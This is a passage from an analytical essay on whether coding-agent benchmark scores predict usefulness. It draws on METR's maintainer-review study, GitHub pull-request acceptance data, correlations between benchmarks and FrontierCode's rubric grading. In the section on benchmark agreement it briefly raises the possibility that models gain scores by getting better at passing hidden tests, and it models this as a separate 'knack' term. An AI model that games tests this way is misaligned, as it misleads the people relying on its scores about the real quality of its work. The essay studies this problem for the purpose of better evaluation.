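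A company may not want to disclose how its scaffold works, and published trajectories can put solutions into the training data of later models. For private tasks, an evaluator can avoid this leak by publishing only whether each attempt passed, under an anonymous task number. That is enough for a paired test, but outsiders can't check whether the passing patches were good, so someone independent would need access to the trajectories.

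## Whether scores predict usefulness outside the benchmark

A well-controlled comparison can show that one agent resolves more benchmark tasks than another. Users also want to know whether the agent with the better score will produce more code they can keep, which depends on two kinds of validity.

Predictive validity is whether scores forecast outcomes such as merged patches. To test it, researchers need both scores and outcomes for the same agents on comparable work, and they need enough agents to tell a real relationship from coincidence. Convergent validity is whether separate measures agree, and testing it requires measures that work in different ways.

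### What maintainers would merge

In March 2026, METR published a fairly direct test of whether benchmark scores predict usefulness. It recruited four developers who maintain projects in SWE-bench Verified (two for scikit-learn, one for Sphinx and one for pytest) and asked them to review patches as if deciding whether to merge them. The 296 AI patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. They came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, all of which now have successors.

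The maintainers also reviewed 47 gold patches, and METR did not tell them which patches humans had written. They accepted only 68% of the gold patches, although their projects had already merged all of them. They rated about 85% as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably over small matters on which reviewers differ.

METR adjusts for this by dividing each agent's acceptance rate by 68%. An agent whose patches the maintainers would accept on 34% of tasks gets an adjusted rate of 34/68 = 50%. Any patch that failed the benchmark's tests counts as rejected. On average, acceptance was 34.9 points below the benchmark score before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards. Those two gaps imply roughly these averages:

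| | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks where the patch passes the tests | 58% | 58% |
| Tasks where maintainers accept the patch | 23% | 33% |

The maintainers accepted about 39% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones. METR says roughly half of the passing AI patches would not be merged even after adjusting for the human acceptance rate, but these figures put the share closer to 42%.

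The adjustment has two weak points. It assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones and never accept a bad patch by mistake. It also relies on only 47 gold patches, so the true baseline could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty, which alone would put the adjusted gap between 16 and 30 points, a large gap even at the low end.

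The gap would also be too wide if the benchmark's tests had rejected patches that maintainers would have accepted. METR checked 31 failing patches on 27 tasks and found this problem on only one task, though it did not choose the patches at random. OpenAI's audits suggest the problem is more common. But even if maintainers would have accepted 10% of the failing patches, the gap would shrink by only about six points.

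The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches. Some patches passed the tests but didn't fix the issue or had bugs of their own. Some broke other code. The rest had quality problems that ordinary tests don't check for, such as being long-winded or ignoring the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude Opus 4 passed review barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but fewer of its patches failed the tests and more were rejected only for quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models'.

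METR also estimated that acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, with a standard error of 5.5 points, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. When METR kept only the models that had been the best at their release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn alone, acceptance improved faster than the score. METR calls the evidence that acceptance improved more slowly weak. The adjusted and unadjusted trends together imply that acceptance still rose by about 18 points a year, so the rising scores reflected some improvement that maintainers valued.

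For someone choosing an agent, the order of the models matters more than the size of the gap. METR estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, once by the tests and once by the maintainers' decisions:

| Model | By the tests | By the maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 6 |
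| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 2 |

The same model comes first on both measures, but GPT-5 drops from second place on one to a tie for last on the other. METR trusts only the overall difference in level, because most of the benchmark's tasks are similar in length and the curve extrapolates beyond them. Five models are too few to establish how well scores predict acceptance.

METR doesn't claim to have found a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and never saw the maintainer's comments, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions or one round of feedback might fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers also reviewed without the automated checks they normally have and may have recognised some of the gold patches. But METR also helped the agents by removing leftover debugging files and asking the maintainers not to penalise missing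 tests.

### Pull requests in the field

Researchers can also look at how often people accept agents' work on real projects. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite acceptance rates of 35% to 64% across 456,000 agent-written pull requests in 61,000 codebases, and contrast them with scores above 70% on SWE-bench Verified.

The figures come from Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, who did collect 456,535 pull requests from GitHub up to June 2025. But they calculated the acceptance rates from a subset of 7,122, or 1.6% of the total, in 856 projects with more than 500 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks). The range covers only three agents: OpenAI Codex at 64%, Devin at 49% and GitHub Copilot at 35%. Another table in the same paper has slightly different rates, along with two more agents and the human pull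 requests from the same projects:

| Author | Accepted | Rejected | Neither | Accepted, as a share of those decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 76.8% | 16.1% | 7.1% | 83% |
| OpenAI Codex | 65.3% | 21.3% | 13.4% | 75% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 32.7% | 14.8% | 62% |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 21.5% | 27.1% | 71% |
| Devin | 48.9% | 48.4% | 2.7% | 50% |
| GitHub Copilot | 38.2% | 32.1% | 29.7% | 54% |

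The "neither" column probably consists of pull requests that were still open when the collection ended. Leaving them out moves Copilot from last place to above Devin, and Cursor above Claude Code (though those two have only 144 and 101 pull requests). Humans rank first either way. Their 77% is a fairer standard for the agents than a benchmark score, because projects reject much human work too. The benchmark scores above 70% also came from the top systems on a leaderboard, not from these five products.

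Acceptance rates are confounded too, partly by the kind of task. Documentation made up 21.3% of Codex's pull requests but 7.8% of the human ones, and projects accepted 88.6% of Codex's documentation pull requests. If Codex had written the same share of documentation as humans, its overall acceptance rate would have been about 61% instead of 65%. Documentation therefore explains only a small part of Codex's lead over the other agents. Differences in difficulty within each category could explain more, but the data don't include difficulty.

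Acceptance rates also depend on how people start and submit the work. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), a project's maintainers assign Copilot an issue, and it writes the fix and opens the pull request by itself. Li and colleagues' timing data suggest that Copilot opens the pull request before it has finished working, so its failed attempts are on record. If another agent's users review its work first and submit only what they like, its failures will be missing from the data, and its acceptance rate will be higher even if it is no better than Copilot.

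Projects also differ in how strict they are. Devin's 2,729 pull requests came from only 130 projects, an average of 21 each, while Codex's 2,686 came from 467. A few strict or lenient projects could therefore change Devin's rate considerably.

Acceptance doesn't always follow a careful review. Li and colleagues found no explicit review for 58.2% of agents' pull requests and 75.3% of human ones. Half of Codex's accepted pull requests closed within 18 minutes, compared with 3.9 hours for human ones. That could mean the changes were plainly right, or that nobody looked closely. Reviews may also be automated. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a finding by He and colleagues that automated review has overtaken human review in projects that adopt agents.

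The field data can't show how well benchmark scores predict acceptance, because nobody can match the pull requests to a benchmark score. Li and colleagues identified agents by signs such as account and branch names, which reveal the product but not the model inside it. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026), in *AIDev*, extended the collection to 932,791 pull requests, but they still list as an open question which ones reach users and stay in the code.

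A better study would assign agents to issues at random within each project, hide which agent wrote each patch, and follow the code for several months. To reliably tell a 60% acceptance rate from a 50% one, it would need nearly 400 pull requests per agent.

### Agreement between benchmarks

The best argument for resolution rates is that they help compare agents, even if they overstate how much of an agent's work people can use. In *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models*, Jiang, Lo and Liu (2025) survey 242 studies and recommend fixed benchmarks for comparing methods under a stable protocol. They warn against comparing absolute rates across benchmark families, since languages and projects vary in difficulty, but consider the relative rankings of models a useful reference. This is sensible for research on agent design, where the aim is to find out whether one change helped,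 but it doesn't establish that the higher-scoring agent will be more useful at work.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) allows a small check of whether different coding scores reflect one general ability. Cognition, the company that makes Devin, published scores for six models on two versions of its own benchmark:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
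| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

The correlation between the columns is 0.91, but it depends on the two leading models. Among the other four it is −0.42, because SWE-2 falls from first of the four to last. With only four models that number means little, but it illustrates how two columns can be highly correlated overall and still rank models of similar strength differently. Correlations will nearly always be high in a collection that includes several generations of models, since newer models are better at almost everything.

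Scores on different benchmarks can also agree for reasons other than engineering skill. Many benchmarks take their tasks from popular open-source projects, and some are subsets of others. A good scaffold can raise a model's score on all of them. Training can too, as it did on six benchmarks in the Surge AI study. If part of that gain came from the model getting better at passing hidden checks, that alone would make the six scores rise together.

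A simple model shows how far this could go. Let $G$ be an agent's engineering skill and $T$ its knack for passing hidden tests, and suppose the two are independent. Two benchmark scores and a measure of usefulness are

$$S_1 = G + T + e_1, \qquad S_2 = G + T + e_2, \qquad U = G + h,$$

where $e_1$, $e_2$ and $h$ are independent noise. If $G$ has a variance of 5, $T$ of 4, each $e$ of 1 and $h$ of 5, then

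$$\operatorname{corr}(S_1, S_2) = \frac{5+4}{10} = 0.9 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \operatorname{corr}(S_1, U) = \frac{5}{\sqrt{10 \times 10}} = 0.5.$$

The benchmarks agree almost perfectly, yet each is only a moderate guide to usefulness. Nobody knows the real variances, and $T$ may be small. A different kind of measure could show how large $T$ is, but more benchmarks of the same kind can't, because they would all contain $T$.

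Testing on private code at least removes some of the shared causes. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* describes 65 tasks taken from the data company's own merged pull requests, nearly all in a codebase with 17 million lines of non-test code, mostly Java and C++. The best agent, Snowflake's own scaffold with Claude Opus 5, solved 62 of the 65 at least once in three attempts. A model is very unlikely to have seen these fixes in training, so the result is good evidence that agents' ability extends beyond famous Python projects. But the grading again uses hidden tests, and the figure is pass@3, which is more lenient than pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt. Changes that spanned Java and C++ were also much harder than changes in Java alone. Across agents, 55% of attempts at the former passed, compared with 80% for the latter.

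### Grading by a maintainer's criteria

FrontierCode tries to build the maintainer's judgement into the benchmark. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, report that more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote its 150 tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. For every task, the maintainer lists what a good patch must do and gives each item a weight. Some items are blockers, meaning faults that would stop a merge. The score is in essence

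$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the patch fails any blocker,} \\ \dfrac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of item $k$ and $c_k$ is 1 if the patch satisfies it and 0 if not. A patch that passes every blocker and earns 60% of the weight scores 60%, while one that would have earned 95% but fails a single blocker scores zero.

Several checks cover things that ordinary benchmarks don't measure. The agent must write its own tests, and those tests must fail on the original, broken code. Another check limits which files the patch may change and how large the patch may be. A language model judges qualities such as readability. A language model also adapts the maintainer's tests to the names the agent chose, so a correct patch shouldn't fail for naming a function differently.

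This kind of scoring can change which model looks better. On DeepSWE, GPT-5.5 led Claude Opus 4.8 by 12 points. On the 50 hardest FrontierCode tasks, Claude scored 13.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, and Claude also led on the larger sets. That fits METR's finding that an earlier OpenAI model wrote lower-quality code than Anthropic's models. But the two benchmarks also differ in their tasks, so the reversal doesn't isolate the effect of grading code quality.

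Written criteria can still be too strict. In one FrontierCode task, the agent must add a function that prints warnings and use it throughout a C++ project. Claude Opus 4.8 called the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly to the error stream. The output is identical, but the patch fails a blocker because the lines could end up in different places if someone later changed the function. The maintainer's objection is reasonable, but in a real review one comment and a quick edit would resolve it, whereas here the agent scores zero. The blocker resembles the narrow tests that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

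If maintainers accept only 68% of patches that their own projects have merged, as METR found, then whether a patch is "mergeable" depends partly on who reviews it. A rubric applies one maintainer's standards consistently to every patch, which makes the score more reliable but not necessarily more valid. Cognition could test the score's validity by giving high-scoring and low-scoring patches to other maintainers of the same projects, without revealing the scores, and seeing which ones they accept.

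Model judges add another source of error. A judge might give higher scores to code that resembles its own, which could favour models from the same company. A model that adapts tests to fit a patch might also mask a real failure. Berndt and colleagues say that researchers still need to validate rubric scores as measures of code quality.

Using several judges helps only in part. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*, announces that another benchmark has switched to a panel of models to reduce the variance of its judgments. If each of $k$ judges has errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two judges' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average is

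$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

If the correlation between judges' errors is $\rho = 0.6$, averaging three judges reduces the typical error by 14%, and no number of judges could reduce it by more than 23%. Language models trained on similar data may well make correlated errors.

Cognition had each task's author try to pass the criteria with a deliberately bad solution, then try to fail them with a good solution that looked different from the reference. Authors also had to write four solutions of varying quality to check that the scores separated them. The company's headline claim about accuracy is less clear. Lu and colleagues say in one place that FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-bench Pro, and in another that it produces 81% fewer misclassifications than other leading benchmarks. These claims differ because misclassifications also include good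 patches that fail.

Outsiders can't check either version, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* rates the benchmark "Not enough info" and takes its results from Cognition's leaderboard. It also notes that the models ran in different scaffolds and that each score comes from the model's best reasoning effort, so small differences between models are hard to interpret. FrontierCode covers more than a test suite of what maintainers care about, but the evidence that its scores predict maintainers' decisions still rests on who wrote the criteria.

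### Evaluating the whole development system

Gorinova and colleagues think better grading isn't enough. They work at Tessl, a company that has built a development system of this kind, and they argue that the thing to evaluate is everything around the model: the scaffold, the project's instructions and tools, the automated checks and the review process. On the Terminal-Bench leaderboard they cite, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in one scaffold and 79.8% in another. (The developers of the higher-scoring scaffold may have tuned it to that benchmark.)

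Gorinova and colleagues divide feedback into three tiers by how long it takes to arrive. Tests and syntax checks take seconds or minutes. Reviews of code quality take minutes or hours. Merges, reversals, failures in use and customer complaints take days or weeks. The last tier is closest to what people care about, but they describe it as "delayed and confounded", and the acceptance data support this. They suggest using the slow signals to decide which of the faster ones to trust. For example, a quality review is worth having if projects with better reviews later undo fewer changes. Benchmarks could be judged the same way, by whether their scores predict these later outcomes.

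Testing agents in a complete system would address the main limitation of METR's study, because an agent would receive the reviewer's comments and try again. Researchers could then count the rounds of review before a merge or the hours of human work per finished change. These measures would distinguish an agent that fails on its first attempt but fixes everything after one comment from an agent that never produces a mergeable change, although both score zero on a benchmark.

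But such results are harder to compare. Companies differ in their code, staff and standards as well as their agents, so a good result at one may not carry over to another. Gorinova and colleagues would therefore keep end-to-end scores, but they also want benchmark designers to test the parts separately, accept any solution that behaves correctly instead of relying on tests made for one reference patch, and require each submission to vary at least one component other than the model. The last requirement would take less effort than a field study and would show how much of a score depends on the set-up.

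A system that produces good patches may still not make developers faster, because they spend time explaining the task, waiting for the result, and reviewing and correcting it. In METR's early-2025 study, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they used AI tools, even though the best models at the time could resolve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified.
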